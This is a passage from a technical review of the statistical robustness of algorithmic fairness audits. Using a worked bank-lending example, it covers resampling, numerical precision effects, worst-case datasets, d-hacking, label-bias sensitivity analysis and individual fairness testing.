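The two tests differ more when there are more data. If every count were 1,000 times larger, the standard error would be 0.23 points and resampling would clearly show a gap of about 5 points. But a larger sample doesn't protect against a small systematic error, and changing 5% of the decisions about qualified members of group B (0.8% of the decisions about all qualified applicants) would still double the gap.

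The count does not show whether those decisions could plausibly change. The decisions most likely to change are those for applicants with scores close to the cutoff, and even differences in the computer's arithmetic can move some of these scores across it. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the records and the cutoff fixed while varying the numerical precision, hardware and software used to run the model. If such a variation changes an applicant's score by $\delta$, the decision can change only if the original score was within $|\delta|$ of the cutoff.

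A language model with 4 billion parameters made the same 204,204 decisions in standard 32-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit. A faster mode that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one graphics processor and 39 on another, but it changed no verdict in the main tests. But when Zhang and Chu weighted the records to represent California's population, this rounding raised one gap from 4.999 to 5.01 points, above their limit of 5. For the simpler models for tabular data, four verdicts were within one decision of changing.

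The low-precision settings that companies often use to save computing costs had larger effects. They changed 6 of the 17 pass-fail verdicts whose sampling interval included the limit and none of the other 43, so resampling had already identified the fragile verdicts. In an additional test with a different cutoff, 8-bit arithmetic changed 10,214 of 75,763 decisions and reduced a gap from 7.4 to 4.6 points, which is outside the sampling interval of 6.5 to 8.1. Resampling missed this change because a sampling interval only describes the effect of drawing different people.

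A model can also pass a fairness test because it selects more people. With 8-bit arithmetic, a larger language model selected 54% of people instead of 45%, and its gap between men and women fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, which was enough to pass. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the cutoff so that the model selected 45% again, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed. An auditor should report the selection rate with the gap.

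### Why accuracy hardly moves

Suppose the bank's test data contain 500 applicants, both qualified and unqualified, and the model is right about 400 of them. If the model refused two more qualified members of group B, accuracy would fall by 0.4 points, but the gap would grow by 5 points. If it also approved two more qualified members of group A, accuracy would return to 80%, and the gap would have risen from 5 to 11 points in total.

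Sampling error affects the two numbers just as differently. Accuracy is an average over all $N$ people, while the gap compares averages over $n_A$ and $n_B$ people. If the rates are similar, the ratio of the variances is approximately

$$\frac{\text{Var}(\text{gap})}{\text{Var}(\text{accuracy})} \approx N\left(\frac{1}{n_A} + \frac{1}{n_B}\right)$$

For the bank this is $500 \times 0.03 = 15$. By this formula the ratio is at least 4, and it equals 4 when the groups are the same size and everyone counts towards the gap. If only half the people count, for example because only half would repay, the minimum is 8.

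An early experiment found ratios of about this size. Kamp, Li Zhao and Kutty (2021), in *Robustness of Fairness*, trained twelve logistic regression models on each of two datasets, COMPAS and South German Credit. The models differed in whether they used the protected attribute, whether training penalised large weights, and whether a correction afterwards aimed at equal opportunity, equalized odds or neither. Kamp and colleagues drew 800 bootstrap samples from 1,150 held-out defendants and 400 held-out borrowers. They defined fairness as 1 minus the absolute equal opportunity difference. These are the results for models without the protected attribute or the penalty:

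| Data | Correction | Accuracy: mean (variance) | Fairness: mean (variance) | Ratio of variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | None | 62.16 (2.17) | 78.32 (20.64) | 9.5 |
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity | 58.72 (2.12) | 96.54 (6.36) | 3.0 |
| German | None | 77.42 (4.53) | 88.97 (35.38) | 7.8 |
| German | Equal opportunity | 75.76 (4.36) | 91.98 (27.71) | 6.4 |

The original tables label everything as percentages, but the variances must be in squared percentage points. For an accuracy of 62.16% on 1,150 people, the expected variance is $0.6216 \times 0.3784 / 1150 = 0.000205$, or 2.05 squared points, close to the 2.17 in the table. The standard deviations in the first row are therefore 1.5 points for accuracy and 4.5 for fairness. The standard deviation for fairness is about three times that for accuracy, and the variance is almost ten times as large.

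Across all models, the ratio of variances was 6 to 11 without a correction and 3 to 7 with one. Since about half the defendants in COMPAS reoffended, group sizes alone would produce a ratio of at least 8 for that dataset. The result is a good reason to avoid small test sets, but it is not evidence that fairness metrics are unusually unstable.

Taking the absolute value of a gap reduces its variance when the gap is near zero, so the lower variance after correction is also less encouraging than it looks. If a signed gap averages zero and has a standard deviation of 4.5 points, its absolute value averages 3.6 points with a variance of about 7.5. The corrected COMPAS model had an average absolute gap of 3.5 points and a variance of 6.4. The correction probably removed most of the average signed gap but left the signed gap almost as variable as before.

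*Beyond Static Bias* (2025) found that dataset bias in CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, was small and almost constant across its five most common conditions, but the fairness gaps of leading models still fluctuated unpredictably. Checking a dataset for bias therefore can't replace resampling the model's results.

### The worst dataset nearby

A bootstrap sample contains only people who are already in the test data. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, instead look for the largest gap in any dataset close to the observed one. They measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one dataset into another by moving its records. If $\pi$ is a plan that pairs each original record $z$ with its new version $z'$, and $c$ is the distance between them, then

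$$W_q(P, Q) = \Big( \min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{E}_{(z,z') \sim \pi}\big[c(z, z')^q\big] \Big)^{1/q}$$

The audit finds the largest absolute gap over all datasets $Q$ with $W_q(P, Q) \le \delta$. Changing someone's group or true outcome counts as an infinite distance, so the audit treats those entries as correct and changes only the other features.

There are infinitely many such datasets, but only moves that change a decision affect the gap. For each person, the software calculates $d_i$, the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change. Let $\xi_i$ be the fraction of person $i$'s weight that it moves there, and $n_{g(i)}$ the number of people in that person's group who count towards the metric. The largest possible increase in the signed gap is

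$$\max_{0 \le \xi_i \le 1} \sum_i \frac{\xi_i}{n_{g(i)}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \xi_i\, d_i^{\,q} \le N \delta^q$$

where the sums include only people whose changed decision would widen the gap. The solution is to take the people with the most gain per unit of cost until the budget runs out. A second calculation covers the opposite direction. This is the record-flipping test with a price attached to each decision.

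With $\delta = 0.01$ and $q = 2$, the squared distances moved by the bank's 500 applicants can add up to at most $500 \times 0.0001 = 0.05$. Suppose two approved, qualified members of group B are each 0.15 from the point of refusal. Moving both to that point uses $2 \times 0.0225 = 0.045$ of this total, so the worst-case gap is at least 10 points. Each of them can move 15 times as far as $\delta$ because the limit applies to an average over everyone. Setting $q = \infty$ limits each person's movement to $\delta$. The distances also ignore logical constraints, so the worst dataset may contain impossible applicants.

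Ehyaei and colleagues tested the method on HELOC, a dataset of home equity credit applications. In each of 10,000 runs, they drew 1,000 records, trained a support vector machine, and calculated both the ordinary gap and the worst-case gap with $\delta = 0.01$ and $q = 2$. They then compared both with the model's gap on the full dataset. The worst-case gap was usually higher than the full-data gap, as intended.

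That is a weak test by itself, because a large enough $\delta$ will always produce a high worst case. An auditor also needs to know how far the worst case exceeds the true gap. The paper proves that the worst-case value is a valid upper bound with high probability when the sample is large enough, but the required size depends on constants whose values the theorem does not give. In practice, the auditor has to base $\delta$ on known measurement errors or tune it with an experiment like the one on HELOC.

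### Changing the mix of groups

Demographic parity can itself be defined as a kind of stability. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that selects 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall selection rate is

$$P(\pi) = 0.8(1 - \pi) + 0.4\pi = 0.8 - 0.4\pi$$

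As $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. This 40-point range is the demographic parity difference. The model satisfies demographic parity only if the overall rate stays the same for every mix of groups. Equal opportunity works the same way when $\pi$ is the share of group 1 among qualified people.

The fairness metric stays at 40 points for every mix, but the overall selection rate changes. If group 1 grows from 20% to 50% of applicants, the approval rate at a bank using this model drops from 72% to 60%, although the bank treats each group as before. This assumes that the people within each group stay the same. In a new city, members of group 1 might have higher incomes, which would change the group's 40% approval rate.

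### Choosing the luckiest sample

Someone who tries several models or several samples and reports the smallest gap will usually make the chosen model look fairer than it is. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, named this after p-hacking, the practice of repeating analyses until one is statistically significant. They trained four kinds of model to reduce the demographic parity difference between men and women, using ten random splits into training and test data. The table shows that difference in percentage points, first averaged over all ten splits and then on the split where logistic regression did best:

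| Model | Boston mortgages: average | Boston mortgages: chosen split | German credit: average | German credit: chosen split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.08 | 6.74 | 9.22 | 0.80 |
| Decision tree | 10.61 | 12.79 | 8.92 | 6.27 |
| Random forest | 9.47 | 10.92 | 8.59 | 3.59 |
| Support vector machine | 9.01 | 8.40 | 8.13 | 5.01 |

Logistic regression had the largest average gap on both datasets but looked fairest on the chosen split. The mortgage data are the stronger example, since the average gaps on the German data are only about a point apart.

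The bank could make the same mistake. Suppose the model's true gap is 10 points and ten teams each test it on their own 240 qualified applicants. There is more than a one in three chance that at least one team will find a gap below 1 point.

An auditor could also select a result by choosing the random seed. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that the audit's recommendation differed in 53.8% of pairs of seeds, even with complete demographic labels. The choice of model can also change the predictions people receive. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), choosing among models within an error tolerance of 0.02 changed an average of 12% of predictions on German credit data.

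Black and colleagues recommend documenting every analysis and registering the planned fairness tests in advance. The tester should also measure the chosen model's gap on data that played no part in the choice. Averaging over several splits helps, but less than it seems, because the splits share records. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Matters*, give the variance of an average of $K$ results with correlation $\rho$ as

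$$\frac{\psi\,\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)}{K}$$

where $\psi$ is the variance of one result. With ten splits and a correlation of 0.1, this is $0.19\psi$, nearly twice the $0.1\psi$ expected from independent results. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that one method is better than another by a margin large enough to matter. This is more useful than naming a winner from the averages.

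### Metrics that never respond

A fairness metric can be stable because it hardly responds to anything. In *Fair Enough*, Majumder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) calculated 30 metrics on 25 different splits of each of seven datasets. For metrics whose ideal value is 0, they followed a widely used toolkit and counted values between −0.1 and 0.1 as fair. In one cluster of six metrics, which measure inequality between groups, the values counted as fair in 40 of 42 cases. On the COMPAS data, one of these metrics, the between-group Theil index, had a median of only 0.002, although the selection rates of the two groups differed by 26 percentage points.

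The index replaces each person's outcome $b$ with the group's average and calculates

$$T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\mu} \ln \frac{b_i}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average. For the bank's 240 qualified applicants, with $b$ equal to 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the index is 0.0003. If the model approved only 5 of the 40 in group B, the gap would be 67.5 points, but the index would be 0.095 and the model would still pass.

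The fixed limit is as much a problem as the metric. The index changes, but its scale is so small that a limit of 0.1 is nearly meaningless. Majumder and colleagues measured responsiveness by the spread of each metric's values, which also depends on scale. Another metric in the cluster, twice the square root of a similar index, showed a much more visible change on COMPAS, where its median fell from 0.088 to 0.052 after a correction for bias.

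The opposite failure occurred with the overall selection rate. This metric does not compare groups, yet it was rated "unfair" on all seven datasets because the toolkit gives its ideal value as 0. Under that rule, a bank that approves more than a tenth of its applicants would count as unfair.

A tester can catch both failures by running the metric on data where the gap between the two groups' approval rates is known. The tester first equalises the rates and confirms that the metric passes, then changes approvals to refusals in one group, a few at a time, and records the gap at which the metric first fails. If that gap is far larger than the auditor would accept, the metric or its pass threshold is unsuitable, however stable the metric's values are.

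## Testing a group fairness metric against wrong labels and missing people

Resampling and the search for the worst nearby dataset both use the recorded outcomes as they are, so they can't show how far a fairness metric would move if a bank had recorded some good borrowers as bad, or had no repayment records for the people it turned away. Sensitivity analysis is designed for such faults. The auditor specifies the fault, draws a causal graph of how it arises, sets a sensitivity parameter for its size, adds any known constraints, and calculates the lowest and highest values the metric could take. Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data and assumptions narrow the metric to a range instead of a single number.

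### Two wrong labels

In the bank's test data, the model approved 30 of the 40 members of group B with the label "qualified". Suppose that up to two of the group's labels are wrong. The effect depends on whose labels they are:

| The two wrong labels | True approval rate of qualified members |
|---|---|
| Two refused people were qualified, but the bank recorded them as unqualified | 30/42 = 0.714 |
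| Two approved people were unqualified, but the bank recorded them as qualified | 28/38 = 0.737 |
| None | 30/40 = 0.750 |
| Two approved people were qualified, but the bank recorded them as unqualified | 32/42 = 0.762 |
| Two refused people were unqualified, but the bank recorded them as qualified | 30/38 = 0.789 |

Every other combination falls between the top and bottom rows. If group A's rate of 80% is right, the equal opportunity difference is between 1.1 and 8.6 points, so the model stays within a limit of 10 points whichever two labels are wrong. With three wrong labels, or 0.6% of the 500 in the test data, the difference could rise to 10.2 points or group B could be ahead.

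The demographic parity difference is the same in every row, because it depends only on people's groups and the model's decisions.

### Three common faults

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, turned this kind of calculation into a general method and applied it to three faults:

| Fault | Example | Sensitivity parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy labels: the recorded outcome stands in for the one that matters | A firm predicts performance reviews because it can't measure the quality of employees directly | Probability that the recorded outcome is wrong |
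| Selection: the data leave out part of the population | A bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to | Share of the population that is missing |
| Other policies of the firm: something else the firm does affects the outcome | High interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default | Average effect of the policy on the outcome |

To measure selection, the auditor has to decide who belongs in the population. The population should include at least everyone the model will be used on, and Fawkes and colleagues think it should sometimes be wider. If women know that a firm rarely hires them, few will apply, and comparing its hires with its applicants could make the firm look fair.

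To evaluate a different policy, the metric has to reflect what would have happened under it. Suppose two members of group B defaulted at a high interest rate but would have repaid at a lower one. If "qualified" means able to repay at the lower rate, the group has 42 qualified members. The approval rate is then between 30/42 and 32/42, depending on how many of those two the model approved.

Fawkes and colleagues also judged which faults affect the standard datasets in fairness research. They excluded datasets with no real decision behind them and report that 14 remained. Proxy labels affected 69% of these, selection 85% and other policies 85%. All had at least one fault, 92% had at least two, and 61% had all three. These percentages can't all be right, since the first three imply an average of 2.39 faults per dataset and the last three imply 2.53. The paper's appendix lists only 12 datasets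 with a real task. Of these, 9 have proxy labels, 11 have selection, 11 have other policies, and 8 have all three.

By either count, most of the datasets have several faults. But the figures show only whether the researchers thought a fault was present, not how large it was. A bank's marketing data, for example, count as affected by selection because some customers didn't answer the phone.

### From a causal graph to a range

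The method assumes that the auditor sees only each person's protected attribute, recorded outcome and prediction. In the graph for proxy labels, the protected attribute and the person's other features affect both the true outcome and the prediction. The recorded outcome depends on the true outcome and the protected attribute, and the auditor can let it depend on the other features too. The auditor can't see those features, so a hidden variable represents them.

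Let $Q$ be the metric, and let $\mathcal{M}(\delta)$ contain every causal model that fits the graph, reproduces the observed data and makes at most a fraction $\delta$ of the labels wrong. For the true model $C$,

$$\min_{\tilde C \in \mathcal{M}(\delta)} Q(\tilde C) \;\le\; Q(C) \;\le\; \max_{\tilde C \in \mathcal{M}(\delta)} Q(\tilde C)$$

There are infinitely many such models, but when every visible variable has only a few values, a finite list of unknowns can describe each one. A decision that depends on which of two groups someone belongs to can follow one of only four rules: always approve, always refuse, approve only group A, or approve only group B. The hidden variable determines which rule applies to each person. A causal model is then a list of the shares of people to whom each combination of rules applies, and the metric is a formula in those shares.

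To find the extremes, the software splits the possible shares into regions and discards any region that can't contain the minimum or maximum. If it runs out of time, the range is wider than necessary but still valid.

### How constraints narrow the range

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, had already derived such ranges by hand for COMPAS, where the labels record new arrests. Someone who reoffends without getting caught looks the same in these data as someone who doesn't reoffend. Fogliato and colleagues therefore assume that errors run in only one direction. In the bank's terms, if the model approved $a$ of the $n$ people recorded as qualified, and the records hide another $h$ qualified people, then

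$$\frac{a}{n+h} \;\le\; \text{true positive rate} \;\le\; \frac{a+h}{n+h}$$

With two hidden people, the range is 30/42 to 32/42, or 0.714 to 0.762. This is narrower than before because the case in the bottom row of the table is no longer possible.

The range narrows to a single value under the stronger constraint that recording errors are unrelated to the model's prediction among people with the same group and true outcome. In the graph, this constraint removes the arrow from the other features to the recorded outcome. Since the model approves 75% of the recorded qualified members, it should approve 75% of the hidden ones too, or 1.5 people on average. The true rate is then 31.5/42, which is still 0.75, and Fawkes and colleagues prove that it stays the same for any number of hidden qualified people.

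That assumption is doubtful for arrests. People in heavily policed areas are more likely to get caught and more likely to have the earlier arrests that raise a risk score. Fawkes and colleagues recommend running the analysis with few assumptions first, so that analysts can see which assumptions narrow the range.

Without such assumptions, the range can be nearly useless. If white defendants in the COMPAS data really reoffended at the rate recorded for Black defendants, then 12% of white defendants reoffended but were labeled as not having done so. Fogliato and colleagues calculate that the chance that the tool ranks a random white reoffender above a random white non-reoffender could then be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The observed figure is about 0.69, and guessing would give 0.5.

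Very few errors can overturn other conclusions. COMPAS appeared to be calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates. If the data hid 20 white reoffenders, all at score level 8, a statistical test would reject calibration. If the data could hide at most 10% of the reoffenders at any score level, the number needed would rise only to 30.

### Which metrics are most fragile

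Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 models on each dataset, combining three kinds of model with six fairness criteria, then calculated how far each metric could change as each fault grew. Demographic parity was the most robust on average, followed by the gaps in false positive and false negative rates. Equalized odds was more fragile because it takes the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity, which compares the share of approved people who are qualified between groups, was the most fragile.

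Demographic parity compares selection rates and doesn't use labels, so wrong labels can't affect it, but missing people can. If 5% of a group is missing and the model selects half of the rest, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 47.5% to 52.5%.

The true positive rate uses labels to decide whom to include, while predictive parity counts the labels of the people the model approved. Suppose the model approved 40 people in group B and 30 of them are qualified. Two wrong labels could lower that share to 28/40 or raise it to 32/40, a range of 10 points, compared with 7.5 for the true positive rate in the earlier example. However, the ranking of metrics by fragility varied between datasets. For German credit and several education datasets, the most fragile tended to be the false negative rate and negative predictive parity, which concerns the people the model refuses.

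Allowing both faults at once made the worst case worse. For a model trained on US census data to satisfy equalized odds, the metric's worst-case value reached its maximum when up to 5% of labels could be wrong and up to 5% of people could be missing.

Such a result may depend more on how the auditor sets the parameter than on the model. In the bank's data, 5% of the labels is 25. If all 25 errors could fall in group B, the group's true positive rate could be from 33% (5/15) to 100% (30/30). If at most two labels in group B could be wrong, the range would be 71% to 79%. An auditor should therefore set a separate limit on the number of wrong labels in each group, and can base the limits on a random sample of labels that someone has checked.

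*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes an experiment with deliberately corrupted labels on photographs of faces. When corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap measured with the corrupted labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, but the gap measured with clean labels rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Wrong labels in the training data also damage the model itself. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), relabelling positive examples from a disadvantaged group as negative harmed fairness more than reducing the number of examples from that group.

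### People with no recorded outcome

Suppose ten more members of group B applied, but the bank turned them down before the model existed, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model would refuse all ten. The group's true positive rate stays at 30/40, or 75%, if none of them would have repaid, but falls to 30/50, or 60%, if all of them would have. The auditor can again calculate demographic parity, because the model's decisions are known.

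An auditor can narrow this range by assuming a limit on how much the missing people differ from the others. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, did this with personal loan applications to a large Australian bank. Among applications that received funding, a credit score's mean squared error was 0.169 for people below the median income and 0.136 for people above it. They then assumed that unfunded applicants might be more likely to default than funded applicants with the same recorded features.

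The gap in error could disappear only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones. A loan officer can judge whether that is plausible, so this breaking point is more useful than a range calculated for one arbitrary parameter value.

Filling in missing outcomes with predictions can bias the metric. According to *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), this bias depends on a group's refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among the people refused. If a bank refuses 40% of a group and overestimates the refused applicants' repayment rate by 10 percentage points, its estimate for the whole group is 4 points too high. A model trained to reduce the measured gap between groups can then do so through this error, without changing the true gap.

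We can sometimes tell which of two models has the higher true positive rate even when their ranges are wide and overlap. Suppose a second model approves 32 of the 40 people instead of 30, and also refuses the ten with no outcome. Its true positive rate is between 64% and 80%, which overlaps with the first model's 60% to 75%. But if $q$ of the ten would have repaid, the rates are $32/(40+q)$ and $30/(40+q)$, so the second model's rate is higher for every $q$.

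Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, apply the same principle to the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity. If the current algorithm is an inefficient compromise under every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under all of them. They can also calculate the trade-off exactly if outcomes are missing at random, meaning that people who were refused a loan would have repaid as often as people with the same recorded features who got one. That assumption fails if loan officers acted on information that isn't in the data.

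Sometimes the protected attribute is missing. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calculates a range for the fairness metric by combining separate datasets that share some variables. The range contained the true value in every test, but the tests used few variables and only one type of metric.

### Altering the protected attribute

A simpler test makes specific changes to the data and repeats the audit. Molinier, Temple and Perrouin (2024), in *FairPipes*, used four operators to alter the protected attribute in test data:

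| Operator | Change |
|---|---|
| Column shuffle | Swaps values among a random share of the records |
| New value | Gives a random share of the records a value that wasn't in the data, such as "null" |
| Column killing | Gives everyone the same value |
| Redistribution | Makes the different values about equally common |

The experiments covered seven kinds of model on three datasets, with both default and tuned settings, for a total of 53,900 runs. Decision trees and small neural networks were the most sensitive, and support vector machines the least. Tuning made support vector machines less stable but decision trees more stable, probably because the tuned trees were smaller and used fewer features. Column shuffling had the least effect of the four operators.

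Support vector machines may be stable simply because Molinier and colleagues did no preprocessing on two of the datasets. A default support vector machine compares records by distance, and without rescaling, a change of 1 in the code for a protected attribute is tiny beside loan amounts in the thousands.

An auditor who repeats this test should give the model the altered attribute but group people by the original one. Grouping by the altered attribute would change the metric even if every decision stayed the same. For example, shuffling the attribute among half the records would roughly halve the demographic parity difference, and column killing would put everyone in one group.

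### Generating whole datasets from causal graphs

Altering one column ignores the relationships between features. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, instead generate complete datasets and check whether common ways of reducing unfairness still work on them:

1. Infer a causal graph from the original data. Some arrows could point either way, so several graphs may fit. In US census data, for example, one algorithm couldn't determine whether gender influences occupation or the reverse.
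2. Estimate the strength of each arrow and create 1,000 slightly different versions of each graph.
3. Generate records from these versions and discard any that are too far from the original data.
4. Train models with and without the practice, and compare their equal opportunity differences.
5. Search for two similar datasets on which the practice has conflicting effects.

They tested eight practices on six tasks, including predictions of income, reoffending and heart disease. The practices included dropping the protected attribute, selecting features and tuning the model's settings. For logistic regression on the census data, keeping only the highest-scoring features raised the gap by 0.23 on one generated dataset, lowered it by 0.08 on another and made no difference on the original data. The contrast between the generated and original data overstates what the causal graphs contribute, since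 it compares the extremes of a long search with a single result.

Two of the practices were post-processing repairs, which adjust a trained model's decisions. Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate cutoff for each group, was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model. Calibrated Equalized Odds, which tries to reduce gaps in error between groups while keeping predicted probabilities accurate, was robust in 2 of 15.

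The paper names four of the five cases where Threshold Optimizer was robust. In all four, the repair was stable because it barely changed the gap, by at most 0.03 in either direction. A bank would care more about whether a repair can make the gap worse. Threshold Optimizer increased the gap by more than 0.05 on at least one generated dataset in 7 of the 15 cases, and Calibrated Equalized Odds did so in 9.

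Some of these failures may come from unrealistic data. The causal models assume linear relationships and no hidden common causes. On average, 17% to 18% of the generated heart disease records and 40% to 53% of the generated census records were close enough to the original data to pass the check in step 3. The printed formula for the true positive rate also divides by everyone in the group rather than by its qualified members. If this is more than a misprint, the reported gaps partly reflect differences in the share of each group that is qualified.

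## Testing individual fairness by altering one person's record

A group fairness metric can be zero even when a model bases decisions on race. If the model denies one applicant a loan solely because of race and approves another applicant of the same race for the same reason, the two decisions cancel out in the approval rates. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) makes this point and proposes testing one record at a time. The auditor changes the race in the record and checks whether the decision changes.

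This is a special case of a more general condition, which Dwork and colleagues wrote in *Fairness Through Awareness* as

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

for any two people $x$ and $y$. Here $M(x)$ gives the probability of each possible decision about $x$, $D$ measures how different two sets of probabilities are, and $d$ measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision. Any constant, such as the $L$ in the version given earlier, is part of $d$. For a yes-or-no decision, $D$ can be the difference between the two chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances may then differ by at most 5 percentage points. A bank with a fixed cutoff breaks this rule whenever very similar applicants fall on opposite sides of it, since one has a 100% chance of approval and the other has none. Dwork and colleagues therefore allow decisions to be partly random.

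The condition resembles the one for stable attributions, but it applies to every pair of people, and $d$ is a judgment about who deserves similar treatment, not just a distance computed from the columns. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or civil rights organization could supply $d$, but admit that obtaining it is one of the hardest parts of their approach.

Even with a perfect $d$, the condition does not guarantee fairness, because a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it. *What's fair about individual fairness* argues more broadly that a system can treat similar people alike and still leave people worse off for no good reason.

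### Searching for discriminatory pairs

Most tests avoid having to choose $d$ by comparing only records that differ in nothing but a protected attribute. If $d$ is zero for such records, both must get the same decision. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAFT*, define a discriminatory pair as two records that meet three conditions:

1. They have the same value for every feature that is not protected.
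2. They have different values for at least one protected attribute.
3. The model makes different decisions about them.

The auditor doesn't need to know which decision is right, so the test needs no repayment records.

Suppose a bank's model adds 0.04 to the score of every man and approves scores of 0.5 or more. A woman with a score of 0.47 would get 0.51 as a man, so her record is half of a discriminatory pair. A woman with a score of 0.30 is not, because the bank would refuse her either way. Pairs exist only where the woman's score is at least 0.46 but below 0.50, and the search has to find records in that band:

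1. Choose a seed record, usually from real data.
2. Change some of its unprotected features.
3. Make a copy with a different value for the protected attribute.
4. Compare the model's decisions about the two records.
5. If they differ, make further small changes to both records and test the results.

Themis, the program by Galhotra and colleagues, samples records at random. Aequitas, a later program, added the search around each hit, but it chooses which features to change in the same way for every record. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes this as a weakness because different features matter for different people. The paper's method, ADF, uses a neural network's gradient to choose the changes for each record. In the bank example, the gradient would show which features move a score towards the band.

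MAFT needs no access to the model's internals. It estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for feature $i$ and 0 for the rest. In tests on neural networks, Wang and colleagues found about 8% more discriminatory records than with ADF and almost 15 times as many as with Aequitas. The method still needs the model's probabilities, not just its decisions, and like other gradient searches it would struggle with decision trees.

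The choice of seeds matters too. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) replaced random seeds with a more diverse selection. Using the resulting records in training left the models with 29% fewer discriminatory records than the best earlier approach did.

Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, use a causal graph to guide existing searches. They noticed that a neural network trained on the Adult data, US census records for predicting income, combined age with marital status much more than with education. Their framework, CausalFT, infers the graph from the training data and picks the feature that the protected attribute affects most. The two records in a pair may then differ in that feature as well as in the protected attribute, and the search perturbs only the other features.

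Du and Chen tested CausalFT on eight datasets with four kinds of model, six existing search methods and three fairness metrics. It improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases (93%), finding up to 420 more discriminatory records, and took at most about 270 seconds longer.

Some of that gain may come from the looser definition of a pair. If a model uses only marital status, two records that differ only in age will always get the same decision. But a single person of 23 and a married person of 33 may get different decisions, and CausalFT would count that pair as evidence of age discrimination. A comparison with a method that ranks features by correlation is better evidence that the causal graph helps, provided that both methods allow a second feature to differ. In that comparison, CausalFT did better in 64% of cases and about equally well in 34%.

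### Which other features should change?

Changing only the protected attribute can produce an impossible person. The Adult data have a "relationship" column with values such as "husband" and "wife". Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, give the example of a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner:

| Sex | Relationship | Predicted income |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Husband | Above $50,000 |
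| Female | Husband | Below $50,000 |
| Female | Wife | Above $50,000 |

If a test changes a man's recorded sex to female but leaves "husband" in place, the altered record describes nobody. The prediction changes, so the test would indicate discrimination. When "husband" is also changed to "wife", the prediction is the same as for the man.

Yu and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen test cases by hand and adjusted the related features. The simple test had a false positive rate of 20.4% and a false negative rate of 27.5%, which correspond to 10 false alarms among 49 harmless cases and 14 misses among 51 discriminatory ones. These errors nearly balance, so the simple test would flag 47 cases as discriminatory, close to the correct total of 51, despite misclassifying 24 of the 100.

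Logical constraints can remove some impossible records. *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests rules such as "nobody below a certain age is married", and the survey *Fairness Testing* (2022) warns of tests that grant a loan to a 10-year-old. When a test changes a husband's sex, however, the auditor should change "husband" to "wife" rather than reject the record, because rejection would exclude every husband and wife from a test of sex discrimination.

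Features that the protected attribute affects but doesn't determine are harder to handle. Suppose the bank uses the earlier score, 0.01 times income minus 0.02 times debt, both in thousands, and approves anyone with 0.2 or more. A woman who earns 38 and owes 10 scores 0.18, so the bank refuses her. The model doesn't use sex, so changing only her recorded sex has no effect. But if employers pay men more and she would have earned 42 as a man, her score would have been 0.22 and the bank would have approved her.

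Under counterfactual fairness, a stricter standard that relies on a causal graph, this refusal is unfair because her sex affected the decision through her income. The argument for this standard is that a bank can pass the simple test just by deleting the column for sex, even if the model can still infer sex from "husband" and "wife". Galhotra and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which Amazon used software to choose areas for free same-day delivery. The software did not consider race, but it excluded minority neighborhoods, often while including every area around them.

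On the other hand, the applicant has to repay the loan from the 38,000 she actually earns. The 42,000 figure comes from a causal model that nobody can check for her individually, and several causal graphs may fit the same data. People also disagree about what a realistic counterpart looks like. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to create some, and their answers varied widely. Some students thought a separated person could still be a husband or wife, while others thought changing the country of origin made the two people too different to compare.

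I think an auditor who changes a person's sex in a record should always change the values that must change by definition, such as "husband" to "wife", and then run the test with and without the changes that sex would cause in other columns. The version without these causal changes shows whether the model uses sex directly, and the version with them shows whether disadvantages from elsewhere affect the decision. Results from the version with causal changes should be reported with the causal graph and the assumed effects. CausalFT runs neither version, because it lets the second feature take other values without checking that the change in the protected attribute would cause them.

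### Why a count of pairs is not a rate

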